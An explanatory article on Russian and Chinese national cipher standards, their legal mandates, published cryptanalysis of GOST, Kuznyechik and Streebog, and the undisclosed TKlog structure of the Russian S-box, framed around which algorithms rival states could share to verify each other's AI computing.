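# Russian and Chinese national cipher standards, and which cryptography rival states could share for AI verification

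## What is a national cipher standard, and why would a rival state distrust it?

A national cipher standard is a cryptographic algorithm that a state has specified and approved, and often made compulsory, for protecting data on its territory. Much of the world's internet traffic relies on the best-known American standards, the cipher AES and the hash function SHA-256. Russia has Kuznyechik and Streebog, and China has a family that includes SM2, SM3 and SM4. The specifications are all public, so anyone can download them and run the algorithms.

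For most purposes each country can use its own algorithms and ignore the others, but not when two states want to check each other's AI computing. Suppose the United States and China agreed on limits to how they train or use AI models, and each wanted evidence that the other's data centres complied. Neither would hand over its models or its customers' data. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper by Cankaya, proposes that devices on the network cables record what goes in and out of the AI servers. The prover, the party whose hardware is being inspected, keeps the recordings. The verifier, the party doing the checking, gets only signed hashes, which are short fingerprints that commit the prover to the data without revealing it. Later the verifier picks some fingerprints at random, and the prover has to feed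 the matching recordings into a sealed evaluation environment.

Cankaya avoids relying on any chip that both sides would have to trust. Several simple devices from separate supply chains compute each hash, and the parties compare the results. But the comparison only works if every device computes the same function. An American chip and a Chinese chip can produce matching hashes every time and still give no protection against a weakness in the hash function itself, which someone designed, usually for a government.

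### The building blocks

A block cipher uses a secret key to encrypt data in blocks of fixed size. AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, so the 16-character text "PAY 100 ROUBLES." fills one block. Encryption turns it into 16 bytes that look random and that depend on the key. Anyone who has the key can decrypt them to recover the text.

Most of the steps inside such a cipher are linear. If all of them were, an attacker who knew a few messages and their encrypted forms could write the cipher as a set of simultaneous equations and solve for the key. The S-box, a small substitution table that is often the only non-linear part of the design, prevents this. For example, a toy S-box might replace the numbers 0 to 7 with 0, 1, 3, 6, 7, 4, 5 and 2. Combining the inputs 1 and 2 with XOR, which is binary addition without carrying, gives 3, which the table turns into 6. Looking up 1 and 2 first gives 1 and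 3, which combine to make 2. If the table were linear, the two results would always match. Real S-boxes often have 256 entries, and designers invite suspicion if they don't explain how they chose them. This happened with the Russian S-box, in which outside cryptographers found a structure that its designers had not disclosed.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fixed-length fingerprint, and changing one letter of a text changes the whole fingerprint. SHA-256 turns the text "abc" into a 256-bit value that begins, in hexadecimal, with ba7816bf. The Chinese SM3 turns the same text into a value that begins with 66c7f0f4.

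Two kinds of failure matter here, and a checking procedure makes them concrete. In the workflow that *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines, the verifier chooses one of the stored hashes and the prover must show a record that hashes to it. A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same hash. A prover who could make one could run a forbidden job and afterwards present the harmless twin. A preimage is an input that produces a given hash, so a prover who could compute preimages could start from the fingerprint alone and build some record to fit it. (If there is already an original record and the attacker finds a different one with the same hash, cryptographers call it a second preimage.)

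Collisions are much easier to find than preimages, because the attacker chooses both inputs. In a room of 23 people, the odds are slightly better than even that two share a birthday, but it takes about 253 people to get even odds that someone was born on one particular day. Similarly, finding a collision in an ideal 256-bit hash takes roughly 2^128 attempts, while finding a preimage takes roughly 2^256.

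People call those exponents "bits of security". NIST, the American standards institute, says in its glossary entry on *security strength* that an algorithm has N bits of strength if breaking it takes 2^N operations. So 128-bit security means about 3.4 × 10^38 operations, which would take a machine performing 10^18 operations per second about 11 trillion years. At 80 bits, which NIST no longer considers sufficiently secure, the same machine would finish in two weeks. In practice, these figures are based on the best published attack, and a government laboratory that has a better one is not obliged to correct them.

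A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can make and that anyone can check with the matching public key. If a recording device signs each hash as it leaves the data centre, the prover cannot later pass off a different list of hashes as the device's output.

A key encapsulation mechanism, or KEM, lets two parties obtain a shared secret key over a line that others can read. Suppose an inspection office publishes a public key. A remote monitoring station runs the KEM with that key to produce a fresh secret and a wrapped copy of it that only the office can open. The station sends the wrapped copy, the office opens it, and both can then use the secret as the key for a block cipher.

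Older public-key algorithms, including SM2, rely on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve quickly. Post-quantum algorithms are designed to resist attacks from such a computer. NIST standardised one of them, the key-encapsulation mechanism ML-KEM, in 2024. Quantum computers threaten hash functions and block ciphers far less, so a verification scheme that relies mostly on hashes has less to replace.

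### Who writes the standards

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, publishes the national cryptographic standards but does not design all of them. Two Belgian cryptographers designed AES and won an open competition with it. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, designed SHA-256.

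Russia's counterpart is Technical Committee 26, which describes its field as encryption, message authentication, digital signatures and similar areas. It also supports the national standards body in international work. Some of its documents are not full standards. Tyschenko's talk on how these documents apply to cryptographic products, *О некоторых особенностях применения межгосударственных стандартов, национальных стандартов, рекомендаций по стандартизации*, lists technical specifications, methodological recommendations and standardisation recommendations alongside the national and interstate standards. The Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic security agency, helped design both Kuznyechik and Streebog.

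China divides the work between a regulator and a technical institute. The State Cryptography Administration supervises cryptography nationwide and, according to NPC Observer's *Cryptography Law of the People's Republic of China*, was the main drafter of the law that governs it. The Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards (ICCS) develops and revises the standards. Its *Introduction to Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program (NGCC)* (2026) describes the institute's February 2025 call for new public-key algorithms, hash functions and block ciphers.

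Intelligence or security agencies have close ties to the standards in at least two of the three countries, so no side can present its own process as obviously neutral. These ties don't prove anything about a particular algorithm, since the agencies also employ many of the people skilled in cryptography.

Three international bodies also set standards that can include national ciphers. ISO/IEC, the joint committee of two standards organisations, adopts algorithms by votes of national delegations, and those votes have sometimes turned into political fights. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes internet protocols and has also published descriptions of national algorithms for information only, which is not an endorsement. 3GPP writes the standards for mobile networks, and its 4G standard includes the Chinese cipher ZUC as an option. China and Russia have both put effort into getting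 their algorithms into international standards. The Chinese institute lists ISO/IEC numbers for SM2, SM3, SM4, SM9 and ZUC, while Technical Committee 26 lists a 2021 ISO/IEC amendment that added CTR-ACPKM, a Russian method of changing keys during encryption.

### What national law makes compulsory

The National People's Congress' *Cryptography Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019), in force since January 2020, sorts cryptography by the secrecy of what it protects. Core cryptography protects state secrets up to the top-secret level, common cryptography protects those up to the secret level, and both are themselves state secrets. Everything else falls under "commercial cryptography", including SM2, SM3 and SM4. Despite its name, this category covers a government office's unclassified records as well as a bank's payments.

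On paper, the commercial category is fairly open. Foreign firms are entitled to equal treatment, officials may not demand source code, and testing is voluntary for most products. But the National People's Congress made certification compulsory for products that affect national security or the public interest. It also provided for import licences and export controls on sensitive items, though not on mass-market goods.

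The rules are tighter for critical infrastructure. Since August 2025, the State Cryptography Administration's *关键信息基础设施商用密码使用管理规定* (2025) has required every cryptographic algorithm, protocol and key-management method in such systems to have passed the state authority's review, and operators to have their cryptography assessed at least once a year. When the regulator put the rules out for comment, it justified them in *关于《关键信息基础设施商用密码使用管理规定（征求意见稿）》的说明* (2024) by saying that some operators piled up cryptographic products without analysing what they needed, and that a few still used uncertified products or unreviewed technology.

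Two drafts from 2026 give more detail. The first is a mandatory standard for cars, which the industry ministry opened for comment on 21 August. Gasgoo's *Mandatory National Standard on Cryptographic Application in Automobile Opens for Public Comments* (2026) reports that it would bar carmakers from using proprietary algorithms that lack standardisation checks or regulatory approval. The standard applies to passenger and goods vehicles, according to USITO (2026), a trade association of American technology firms in China, and the comment period ended on 20 October. The second draft, which the national cybersecurity standards committee released on 20 November, translates the critical-infrastructure duties into engineering requirements. Operators who fail to comply already face fines of 100,000 to 1 million yuan, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Seeks Public Comment on National Cryptography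 Standard for Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

In Russia, companies need a licence from the FSB to develop cryptographic products for clients, as NVBS (2025) announced on receiving one. The FSB also sets the rules for government systems. Its *Об утверждении Требований о защите информации, содержащейся в государственных информационных системах* (2022) set out requirements in October 2022, and the agency approved new ones, Order No. 117, in March 2025. According to www1.ru's *Russian Government Services Obligated to Report Cyber Incidents to FSB* (2025), cryptographic tools are now also compulsory in the systems of state enterprises and institutions, but the order excludes the highest authorities and systems that hold state secrets. For the digital rouble, slides by the Russian security firm CIBIT (2025) list requirements to use only certified cryptographic tools and to give authorised state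 bodies access. The access requirement is not evidence of a weak cipher, but a foreign reader will notice that the agency that certifies the cryptography works for a state that also wants access to the payment system.

The American rule is narrower but just as strict where it applies. Federal agencies that need cryptography must use modules (the hardware or software that carries out the algorithms) that have passed NIST's Cryptographic Module Validation Program. NIST runs the programme jointly with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, a branch of Canada's signals-intelligence agency. Unvalidated cryptography counts as no protection: "in effect the data would be considered unprotected plaintext". An agency that encrypted its files with Kuznyechik or SM4 alone would, for legal purposes, have left them unencrypted. NIST warns that validation gives no assurance that a product uses its validated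 module correctly, a limit that matters for any shared system.

These rules would affect a verification agreement. China's definition of critical infrastructure includes any facility whose disruption could severely endanger national security, and a large AI data centre might well qualify. A monitoring device inside it could then need an algorithm that Beijing has reviewed. In the United States, a private data centre can use any algorithm, but a federal agency acting as verifier probably cannot. Unless the agreement created an exemption, each government's own law might prevent it from relying only on the other's algorithm.

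### Three grounds for distrust

Legal duties explain why states use their own algorithms, but not why they are wary of foreign ones. That distrust covers at least three different worries, and evidence that settles one may not settle the others.

The most serious concern is a deliberate backdoor, a weakness that helps those who know of it. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than a hundred governments during and after the Cold War. In 2020 The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines to read customers' messages. The Soviet Union and China, suspicious of the firm's Western ties, were never customers.

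Crypto AG's customers could not easily inspect what they had bought, whereas anyone can study a published standard. But publication doesn't guarantee that a standard is safe. NIST published and later withdrew Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that many cryptographers believe contained an NSA backdoor. A rival can also consider whether a state protects its own secrets with the algorithm it offers to others. The NSA allows AES for top-secret data, which counts in AES's favour, although it keeps classified algorithms as well. Chinese law requires state secrets to be protected with algorithms that outsiders cannot see, so SM3 and SM4 lack similar support. That is weak evidence against them, since a state may have other reasons for keeping its best ciphers secret.

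Even if its designers acted in good faith, an algorithm can contain a mistake that their government finds first. That government could then exploit the flaw for years while a rival believes such an attack is impossible. Governments have channels that bring such discoveries to them early. Under the 2025 Chinese rules, the authorities in charge of each critical sector must promptly report major cryptographic threats to the State Cryptography Administration, the internet regulator and the police, but the rules do not require anyone to publish them. In the United States, officials use an interagency procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to disclose a flaw in a product or keep it for intelligence use. A rival has good reason to assume that either government would hesitate to disclose a working attack. The best defence is probably years of attempts to break the algorithm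 by people who answer to neither government, so the amount of public analysis an algorithm has received is about as important as its design.

The remaining worry is dependence on a foreign authority, which would apply even to a perfect algorithm. Whoever controls a standard can revise it, and whoever certifies products can withdraw the certificate. Once a module's validation is revoked, NIST no longer permits federal agencies to use it. Under the validation programme's timetable, modules tested against the older FIPS 140-2 rules also ceased to be acceptable for new systems after 21 September 2026. These are routine US decisions, but a Russian or Chinese ministry that relied on the same certificates would have no say in them. Russia's response to this kind of dependence extends well beyond cryptography. Since September 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to use software from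 a domestic register, although ministries told www1.ru (2025) that the switch had not yet happened.

Dependence is the easiest of the three worries for negotiators to address. A state can keep using a mathematical specification without its author's approval, so two states could write a fixed version of an algorithm into their agreement, build their own devices from it, and require both to approve any change. But no treaty clause can fix a weakness that only one of them knows about.

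## How do Kuznyechik and Streebog work, and how well do they resist attack?

Russia adopted the hash function Streebog in 2012 and the block cipher Kuznyechik ("grasshopper") in 2015. They succeeded a Soviet cipher, GOST 28147-89, and a hash function built on it. The current standard still includes the old cipher, under the name Magma. In 2011 cryptographers published the first attack that can recover any Magma key faster than trying every key. Nobody has published such an attack on full Kuznyechik. An attack on full Streebog-512 is faster than brute force, but the version that takes the least computation needs a message with roughly as many bytes as the observable universe has atoms.

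### The Soviet cipher that became Magma

The Soviet Union secretly developed GOST in the 1970s as its alternative to DES, then the American standard. GOST's general design became public in 1994, according to *Improved Attacks on Full GOST* by Dinur, Dunkelman and Shamir. DES had a 56-bit key and 16 rounds, or passes through the cipher's basic steps. GOST has a 256-bit key and 32 rounds, so it looked much safer, and DES was indeed broken first.

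GOST encrypts eight bytes at a time, as two 32-bit halves. Each round adds a 32-bit piece of the key to one half and passes the sum through eight S-boxes that work on four bits each. It then rotates the result by 11 bits, XORs it into the other half and swaps the halves. The key consists of eight 32-bit pieces. The first 24 rounds use them in order three times, and the last eight rounds use them in reverse.

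The original standard did not specify the S-boxes. Each industry used its own set (Isobe, *A Single-Key Attack on the Full GOST Block Cipher*), so users had to trust whoever supplied the tables. *GOST R 34.12-2015* (RFC Editor) describes Magma as an updated version of the old cipher. Magma has a single published set of S-boxes.

The simple key order turned out to be the weak point. If the two halves of a block are equal after 24 rounds, swapping them changes nothing, so the last eight rounds, with their reversed keys, exactly undo the eight before them. The output is then the same as the state after round 16, and the attacker has to break only 16 rounds instead of 32. This happens for about one block in 2^32. An attacker who has that many blocks in both plain and encrypted form, about 34 gigabytes, can expect one of them to have this property and can try each in turn.

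Isobe used this in 2011 to recover the key with 2^225 computations, compared with 2^256 for trying every key. His attack needed an impractical amount of memory (2^64 words) and assumed invertible S-boxes, which GOST does not require. Dinur and colleagues removed the assumption and cut the memory to 2^36. They also found a faster attack using blocks that the first eight rounds leave unchanged, and that are therefore still unchanged after 24. These blocks are much rarer, so the attacker needs about 2^64 blocks, but the time falls to 2^192. Courtois (2012) reduced it to 2^179 with a different method. For an attacker with only 2^32 blocks, *Cryptanalysis of GOST in the multiple-key scenario* gives a best time of 2^191.

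The 2^179-step attack on GOST breaks the cipher in the cryptographers' sense, because it is faster than trying every key. At 10^18 operations per second, it would still take about 2 × 10^28 years. The attack also needs 2^64 blocks in both plain and encrypted form, as many as a 64-bit cipher has, and someone who has seen nearly all of them can already read almost any message without the key. The short block is a bigger problem in practice. After about 2^32 blocks under one key, matching encrypted blocks start to leak information about the text, so users of Magma have to change keys often.

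### How Kuznyechik encrypts a block

Kuznyechik has a 128-bit block and a 256-bit key. The FSB designed it with the company InfoTeCS. *GOST R 34.12-2015* (Dolmatov, 2016) gives an English specification with worked examples. The cipher runs nine identical rounds and then adds one more key, so it needs ten round keys of 128 bits.

A round begins by XORing the block with the round key. In Dolmatov's example, the block starts with the hexadecimal byte 11 and the key with 88, which gives 99. The cipher then replaces each of the 16 bytes using the S-box, a 256-entry table that maps 0 to 252, 1 to 238, 2 to 221, 3 to 17, and so on in decimal. The 99 becomes e8. The last eight bytes of the example all equal ff after the XOR, so they all become b6.

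Next the linear layer mixes the bytes. It works as a shift register, a row of 16 cells with one byte in each. One step multiplies every byte by a fixed coefficient and XORs the products into a new byte. That byte enters on the left, everything else moves one place to the right, and the last byte drops out. The coefficients, from left to right, are 148, 32, 133, 16, 194, 192, 1, 251, 1, 192, 194, 16, 133, 32, 148 and 1. The multiplication takes place in GF(2^8), a number system with one element for each byte value. It treats bytes as polynomials and reduces each product modulo x^8 + x^7 + x^6 + x + 1, so that the result is again a single byte. (The formula in Dolmatov's text has a misprint that uses the first byte twice and skips the second. Anyone who programs it that way will fail his test examples.)

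After 16 steps, none of the original bytes remain. In the example, the eight identical b6 bytes become cf, 4a, 2f, 92, 49, 14, 08 and 30. If two blocks differ in one byte before this layer, they differ in all 16 after it, whereas AES takes two rounds to spread a change that far.

The first two round keys are the two halves of the main key. To make each later pair, the cipher puts the previous pair through eight rounds of a swapping structure like GOST's. Each round uses Kuznyechik's own S-box and linear layer, with a fixed constant in place of a key. Doing this four times gives the other eight of the ten keys. The constants are different every time, so the round keys do not repeat in the way Isobe exploited.

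### The best attack on Kuznyechik

In 2015, the year Russia approved Kuznyechik, AlTawy and Youssef attacked five of the cipher's nine rounds (*A Meet in the Middle Attack on Reduced Round Kuznyechik*). Biryukov, Khovratovich and Perrin later attacked seven rounds (*Multiset-Algebraic Cryptanalysis of Reduced Kuznyechik, Khazad, and secret SPNs*).

Their attack treats each output bit of a cipher as a polynomial in the input bits. The polynomial's degree is the largest number of input bits multiplied together in any term, which is at most 127 for a 128-bit cipher. The S-box has degree 7, so the degree is at most 7 after one round and 49 after two. Growth then slows near the maximum, so the degree is at most 116 after three rounds, rather than 127, and at most 126 after four.

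An attacker can detect that missing last step, because XORing all the outputs after four rounds for a suitable set of 2^127 inputs always gives zero. By guessing one byte of the first round key, the attacker can choose texts that form such a set after the first S-box layer, which adds a round at the start. The attacker then guesses parts of the last two round keys, decrypts two rounds and checks whether the sum is zero. Wrong guesses usually fail this check. The full attack covers seven rounds and takes 2^155 time and 2^140 memory.

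*Partial Sums Meet FFT* (Dunkelman, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) made this attack more than 80 times faster, reducing its time to about 2^148. The attack still needs the encryptions of all 2^128 possible blocks under one key. As with GOST, an attacker who had those would not need the key, so the attack is useful only for measuring the security margin, which is two rounds out of nine.

More recent papers have not reduced Kuznyechik's security margin. *Extended c-differential distinguishers of full 9 and reduced-round Kuznyechik cipher* (2025) reports a nine-round result only for a variant without the first key addition, where an attacker knows exactly what enters the first S-boxes. Its key recovery against the standard cipher covers two rounds. *Integral Distinguishers and a 4-Round Key-Recovery Attack on Kuznyechik* (Kumar, Dutta and Mandal, 2026) also leaves out the first key addition.

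### How Streebog hashes a message

Streebog's predecessor, the GOST hash function, also had weaknesses. *Cryptanalysis of the GOST Hash Function* describes a collision attack that takes 2^105 operations and a preimage attack that takes 2^192, compared with 2^128 and 2^256 for an ideal hash of the same length. The preimage attack exploits weaknesses in the GOST cipher used inside the hash.

The FSB and InfoTeCS also designed the replacement. Dolmatov and Degtyarev (2013), in *GOST R 34.11-2012*, describe two versions, with outputs of 256 and 512 bits. Both cut the message into 512-bit blocks and keep a 512-bit internal state, h, which starts as all zeros in the long version and as the byte 01 repeated 64 times in the short one. For each block m, a compression function computes the new state:

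g_N(h, m) = E(LPS(h ⊕ N), m) ⊕ h ⊕ m

Here ⊕ means XOR, and N is the number of message bits already processed. E is a block cipher that encrypts m under a key made from h and N. Anyone who knows the key can run E backwards, so the formula XORs h and m into E's output.

E arranges its 64 bytes in an 8 × 8 grid and applies 12 rounds, followed by a final key addition. Each round XORs in a round key, applies Kuznyechik's S-box to every byte (step S), swaps the grid's rows with its columns (P) and mixes the eight bytes of each row (L). AES rounds are similar but use a smaller grid. The round keys come from applying S, P and L repeatedly, with a fixed constant XORed in each time. The choice of constants affects Streebog's security. In *Watch your Constants*, AlTawy and Youssef (2014) produced a collision in a modified Streebog by choosing its constants for that purpose.

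As it processes the message, Streebog also keeps a checksum, the sum of all the blocks modulo 2^512. It pads the last block with a 1 bit and zeros, then runs the compression function twice more, once on the total length and once on the checksum. The 512-bit version outputs the final state, and the 256-bit version outputs half of it.

### The 2014 attack on full Streebog-512

The counter should prevent a known second-preimage attack on long messages. Hashing a message of 2^k blocks produces 2^k intermediate states. An attacker can look for a block that leads to any one of them, then copy the rest of the original message from there. In a plain 512-bit design, this takes about 2^(512−k) attempts instead of 2^512. The counter makes each step depend on its position in the message, so blocks copied from one position should not work in another. Streebog's designers claimed resistance to this kind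 of attack.

Guo, Jean and colleagues (2014) found in *The Usage of Counter Revisited* that Streebog's counter mostly cancels itself out. Streebog XORs the counter i into the state before step i, but it also XORs the old state into the output. (The paper numbers blocks instead of counting bits, which makes no difference to the attack.) The step can therefore be rewritten so that i is XORed in at the beginning and again at the end, with a function in between that does not depend on i. The i at the end of one step is then XORed with the i + 1 at the start of the next, leaving only i ⊕ (i + 1). From position 0 onwards, this takes the values 1, 3, 1, 7, 1, 3, 1, 15. The first seven values return at position 8 and again at 16. Longer patterns repeat at larger intervals, so an attacker can build a piece of message for one position and use it at many others.

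The forged message must also have the right length and checksum. To match the length, Guo and colleagues build pairs of fragments, one short and one long, that lead to the same state, then choose from each pair to reach the required length. To match the checksum, they put 512 two-block segments at the start of the message. Each segment has two versions that lead to the same state but whose sums differ by a power of two (1 for one segment, 2 for another, then 4 and so on). By choosing a version of each segment, the attacker can reach any total, just as any number can be written in binary.

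The whole attack takes about 2^266 evaluations of the compression function, far below the ideal 2^512, if the original message has at least 2^259 blocks, or about 6 × 10^79 bytes. For a shorter message of 2^x blocks, the number rises to around 2^(523−x), so forging a match for an exabyte of data would take about 2^469 evaluations.

The attack's 2^266 steps are still more than the 2^256 that an ordinary collision search on Streebog-512 requires. The attack also doesn't help against Streebog-256, because brute force finds a second preimage there in 2^256 steps. Guo and colleagues concluded that Streebog is only marginally stronger than a design with no counter. The American SHA-2 family has no such counter, so the attack defeats an extra protection in Streebog but is hardly a reason to prefer SHA-2.

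Attacks on the rounds themselves stop well short of the full 12. In 2013 researchers found collisions for 9.5 rounds of the compression function alone, where the attacker has more freedom than in the complete hash. For the complete hash, published collision attacks reached 6.5 rounds of Streebog-256 and 7.5 of Streebog-512 by 2014, and preimage attacks reached 8.5 rounds of Streebog-512 in 2022. Sedov (2015), in *The security of GOST R 34.11-2012 against preimage and collision attacks*, proved Streebog secure against both. Proofs of this kind rely on assumptions about the components, so they are stronger evidence for the way Streebog chains its blocks than for its S-box.

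### How much margin is left

| Target | Rounds broken | Time | Ideal cost | Data | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOST 28147-89 | 32 of 32 | 2^225 | 2^256 | 2^32 blocks | 2011 | Isobe |
| GOST 28147-89 | 32 of 32 | 2^192 | 2^256 | 2^64 blocks | 2012 | Dinur and colleagues |
| GOST 28147-89 | 32 of 32 | 2^179 | 2^256 | 2^64 blocks | 2012 | Courtois |
| Kuznyechik | 5 of 9 | 2^140 | 2^256 | 2^113 blocks | 2015 | AlTawy and Youssef |
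| Kuznyechik | 7 of 9 | 2^155 | 2^256 | 2^128 blocks | 2016 | Biryukov and colleagues |
| Kuznyechik | 7 of 9 | 2^148 | 2^256 | 2^128 blocks | 2024 | Dunkelman and colleagues |
| Streebog-512, second preimage | 12 of 12 | 2^266 | 2^512 | message of 2^259 blocks | 2014 | Guo and colleagues |

AES-128 is in a similar position to Kuznyechik, with attacks on seven of its ten rounds. Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini used an AI model to improve one of these attacks, as described in *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026). The attack remains impractical and does not work on the full cipher. *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* uses the mathematical structure of the S-box to reduce the number of key guesses by a factor of 256. Kuznyechik's S-box also has a structure, which far fewer people have studied. If AI tools can still improve attacks on the world's most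 heavily analysed cipher, they may well find more to exploit in Kuznyechik.

### Who has done the analysis

Russia standardised Kuznyechik and Streebog without an open competition, as Perrin notes in *On the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik*. Biryukov and colleagues found that the Kuznyechik specification came with neither a design rationale nor a security analysis, so outside researchers had to start from the algorithm alone.

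A Russian review of Kuznyechik's first ten years, *Огонь, вода и медные трубы* (Ivanov, Matyukhin and colleagues, 2025), lists about 20 studies of its strength. More than half are by Russian authors, and many of those show that some type of attack does not work. For instance, Fomin (2023) proved in *On the Impossibility of an Invariant Attack on Kuznyechik* that no set of blocks defined by certain S-box properties passes through a round unchanged. Russian researchers have also attacked weakened versions. Kiryukhin, for example, ran a practical attack on five rounds, but the key schedule was drastically shortened and the attack used encryptions under many related keys.

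Every ordinary single-key attack on five or more rounds in the review, including those that set the security margin, came from researchers in Canada, Luxembourg, Israel or France. A Canadian team also showed that someone who can disturb a chip during the last rounds of encryption can recover the key from very few faulty outputs. The cipher's extra rounds do not help against this, so a device in a rival's building would need physical protection.

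The review concludes that ten years of work have revealed no cryptographic weakness. Two of its four authors, Matyukhin and Shishkin, had helped present the draft of Streebog in 2012, so a foreign government would trust that conclusion somewhat less. But that government can check the attacks itself, and the published ones reach no more than seven rounds.

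## What hidden structure was found in the Russian S-box?

Kuznyechik and Streebog share an S-box called π. Between 2015 and 2019, researchers in Luxembourg and France worked out that a short formula produces all 256 of its entries. The designers had not disclosed this formula, and they deny having used it. The researcher who found it knew of no attack that exploits it, and its existence does not prove that anyone meant to weaken the algorithms.

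### Two partial answers

Cryptographers judge an S-box partly by its linear approximation table. Each row stands for a choice of input bits and each column for a choice of output bits. The XOR of the chosen input bits equals the XOR of the chosen output bits for some fraction of inputs, and the entry measures how far that fraction is from one half. The columns are unrelated in a random S-box, but 15 columns in the table for π looked alike. Each had exactly 16 zeros, and its remaining entries were all between 4 and 12 in absolute value. These columns showed up as stripes in an image of the table.

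Biryukov, Perrin and Udovenko announced in *The Secret Structure of the S-Box of Streebog, Kuznechik and Stribob* (2015) that π had an unpublished structure, and in 2016 they explained how the stripes had led them to it. The pattern let them remove a linear layer from each end of π. The remaining part splits a byte into two four-bit halves, l and r. It resembles a small Feistel network, the swapping structure of DES and GOST, but where those ciphers use XOR, it uses multiplication in GF(2^4), a number system with 16 elements.

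If r is zero, l goes through one 16-entry table. Otherwise the structure divides l by r and looks up the result in a second table. It then multiplies r by a factor that depends on the new l, and looks up the product in a third.

Engineers could use this structure to build a circuit for π with 2.5 times less area and an eighth of the delay. But Biryukov and colleagues called the choice of components puzzling. One of the small tables gives the worst possible protection against differential attacks, because a certain change in its input always causes the same change in its output.

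In *Exponential S-Boxes*, Perrin and Udovenko (2016) found similar oddities in the S-box of BelT, the Belarusian standard cipher, but in the rows of its linear approximation table. BelT's designers had explained their method in a local journal. They filled the S-box with successive powers of one element of GF(2^8), the field of byte values, and inserted a zero. Inverting an S-box swaps the rows and columns of its linear approximation table, so the stripes in the columns of π's table suggested the inverse of a table of powers, which is a table of logarithms.

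In this field every non-zero byte is a power of one fixed byte, α, and the exponent is the byte's logarithm. Adding c to the exponent multiplies the byte by α^c. If π was a disguised logarithm, changing its output in the right way should therefore multiply its input by a fixed factor. Perrin and Udovenko tried every possible XOR constant on the output, and four worked: 18, 38, 36 and 48. For all but 16 bytes, XORing these constants into the output multiplied or divided the input by α, α^2, α^4 and α^8 respectively.

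They then listed the logarithms of π's inputs in 16 rows, in an order based on these constants. Fifteen rows held consecutive integers (1 to 16, 18 to 33, 35 to 50 and so on), and the remaining row held the multiples of 17 that the others skip. The resulting decomposition still needed some clumsy arithmetic. Perrin and Udovenko saw no good reason to build an S-box in either of the two ways, and guessed that both were side effects of a simpler "master decomposition".

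### The TKlog

In *Partitions in the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik*, Perrin (2019) identified the hidden structure. He started with a new program that searches for vector spaces, which here are sets of bytes closed under XOR. The first decomposition implied that π maps one 16-element space of inputs onto another 16-element space. The program found two such input spaces, and the count rose to 16 when Perrin also allowed sets that differ from a space by one element. Streebog's linear layer maps these same input sets to one another. Because that layer multiplies bytes in GF(2^8), Perrin suspected that the sets were also related to one another by multiplication in this field.

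After what he described as a long and tedious process of rewriting, he arrived at three lines:

π(0) = κ(0)

π(α^(17j)) = κ(16 − j), for j from 1 to 15

π(α^(i+17j)) = κ(16 − i) ⊕ (α^17)^s(j), for i from 1 to 16 and j from 0 to 14

Here α is the byte 2, and multiplication reduces products modulo x^8 + x^4 + x^3 + x^2 + 1. For a non-zero input byte, i is the remainder and j is the quotient when the byte's logarithm is divided by 17. The function κ turns a four-bit number into a byte. It starts from 252 and XORs in 18 if the number's 1-bit is set, 38 for the 2-bit, 36 for the 4-bit and 48 for the 8-bit. Those last four values are the constants from the Belarusian clue. The function s shuffles the numbers 0 to 14 into the order 0, 12, 9, 8, 7, 4, 14, 6, 5, 10, 2, 11, 1, 3, 13.

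Other choices of polynomial, κ and s give other tables of the same kind. The one condition on κ is that its constants and the subfield GF(2^4) together generate all 256 bytes. Perrin named the family TKlog, after the Russian initials of Technical Committee 26 and the logarithm.

The first three entries are easy to compute by hand.

- **π(0):** The first line gives κ(0), which is 252.
- **π(1):** The script that Perrin published in *On the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik* takes the logarithm of 1 as 255, which is valid because α^255 = 1. Since 255 = 0 + 17 × 15, i is 0 and j is 15. The second line gives κ(1) = 252 ⊕ 18 = 238. (With a logarithm of 0, the script would compute κ(16) as 252, and the table would contain 252 twice.)
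- **π(2):** The logarithm of 2 is 1, so i is 1 and j is 0. The third line gives κ(15) ⊕ (α^17)^0. All four bits of 15 are set, so κ(15) = 252 ⊕ 18 ⊕ 38 ⊕ 36 ⊕ 48 = 220. Anything to the power 0 is 1, and 220 ⊕ 1 = 221.

All three match the Russian standard, and the script also reproduces the other 253 entries. Anyone can run it and compare the output with the standard, so nobody has to trust the researchers about this.

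### Cosets to cosets

The formula also shows a regularity that is hard to see in the table. GF(2^8) contains a copy of the smaller field GF(2^4), which consists of the bytes 0, 1, 10, 11, 68, 69, 78, 79, 146, 147, 152, 153, 214, 215, 220 and 221. Adding or multiplying any two of them gives one of the 16. Multiplying the 15 non-zero ones by a fixed non-zero byte gives a multiplicative coset, and XORing them with a fixed byte gives what Perrin, using the term slightly loosely, calls an additive coset. The 255 non-zero bytes split into 17 multiplicative cosets. One of these is the non-zero part of the subfield, and π maps each of the other 16 exactly onto an additive coset.

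Three members of the subfield, 1, 10 and 11, are enough to show this. The table lists the value of π at the product of each member with 2, with 4 and with 8.

| Multiplier | Inputs | Outputs of π | XOR with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 20, 22 | 221, 147, 153 | κ(15) = 220 | 1, 79, 69 |
| 4 | 4, 40, 44 | 207, 129, 139 | κ(14) = 206 | 1, 79, 69 |
| 8 | 8, 80, 88 | 251, 181, 191 | κ(13) = 250 | 1, 79, 69 |

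The results all belong to the subfield and are the same in every row, so π acts on each coset in the same way, apart from one constant. A table could send cosets to cosets without this second regularity, so π is even simpler than its main property requires.

Other S-boxes also respect cosets. The AES S-box inverts its input in GF(2^8), which sends multiplicative cosets to multiplicative cosets. But the AES designers foresaw that such a simple function might invite algebraic attacks, so they added a step that breaks up the field structure. *Streebog and Kuznyechik* (Perrin, 2019) points out that they explained these reasons in their proposal and noted that users who suspected a trapdoor could substitute another S-box. An ordinary logarithm also turns multiplicative cosets into additive ones, but its outputs are integers with a different kind of addition, whereas π's outputs are in the same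 field as its inputs.

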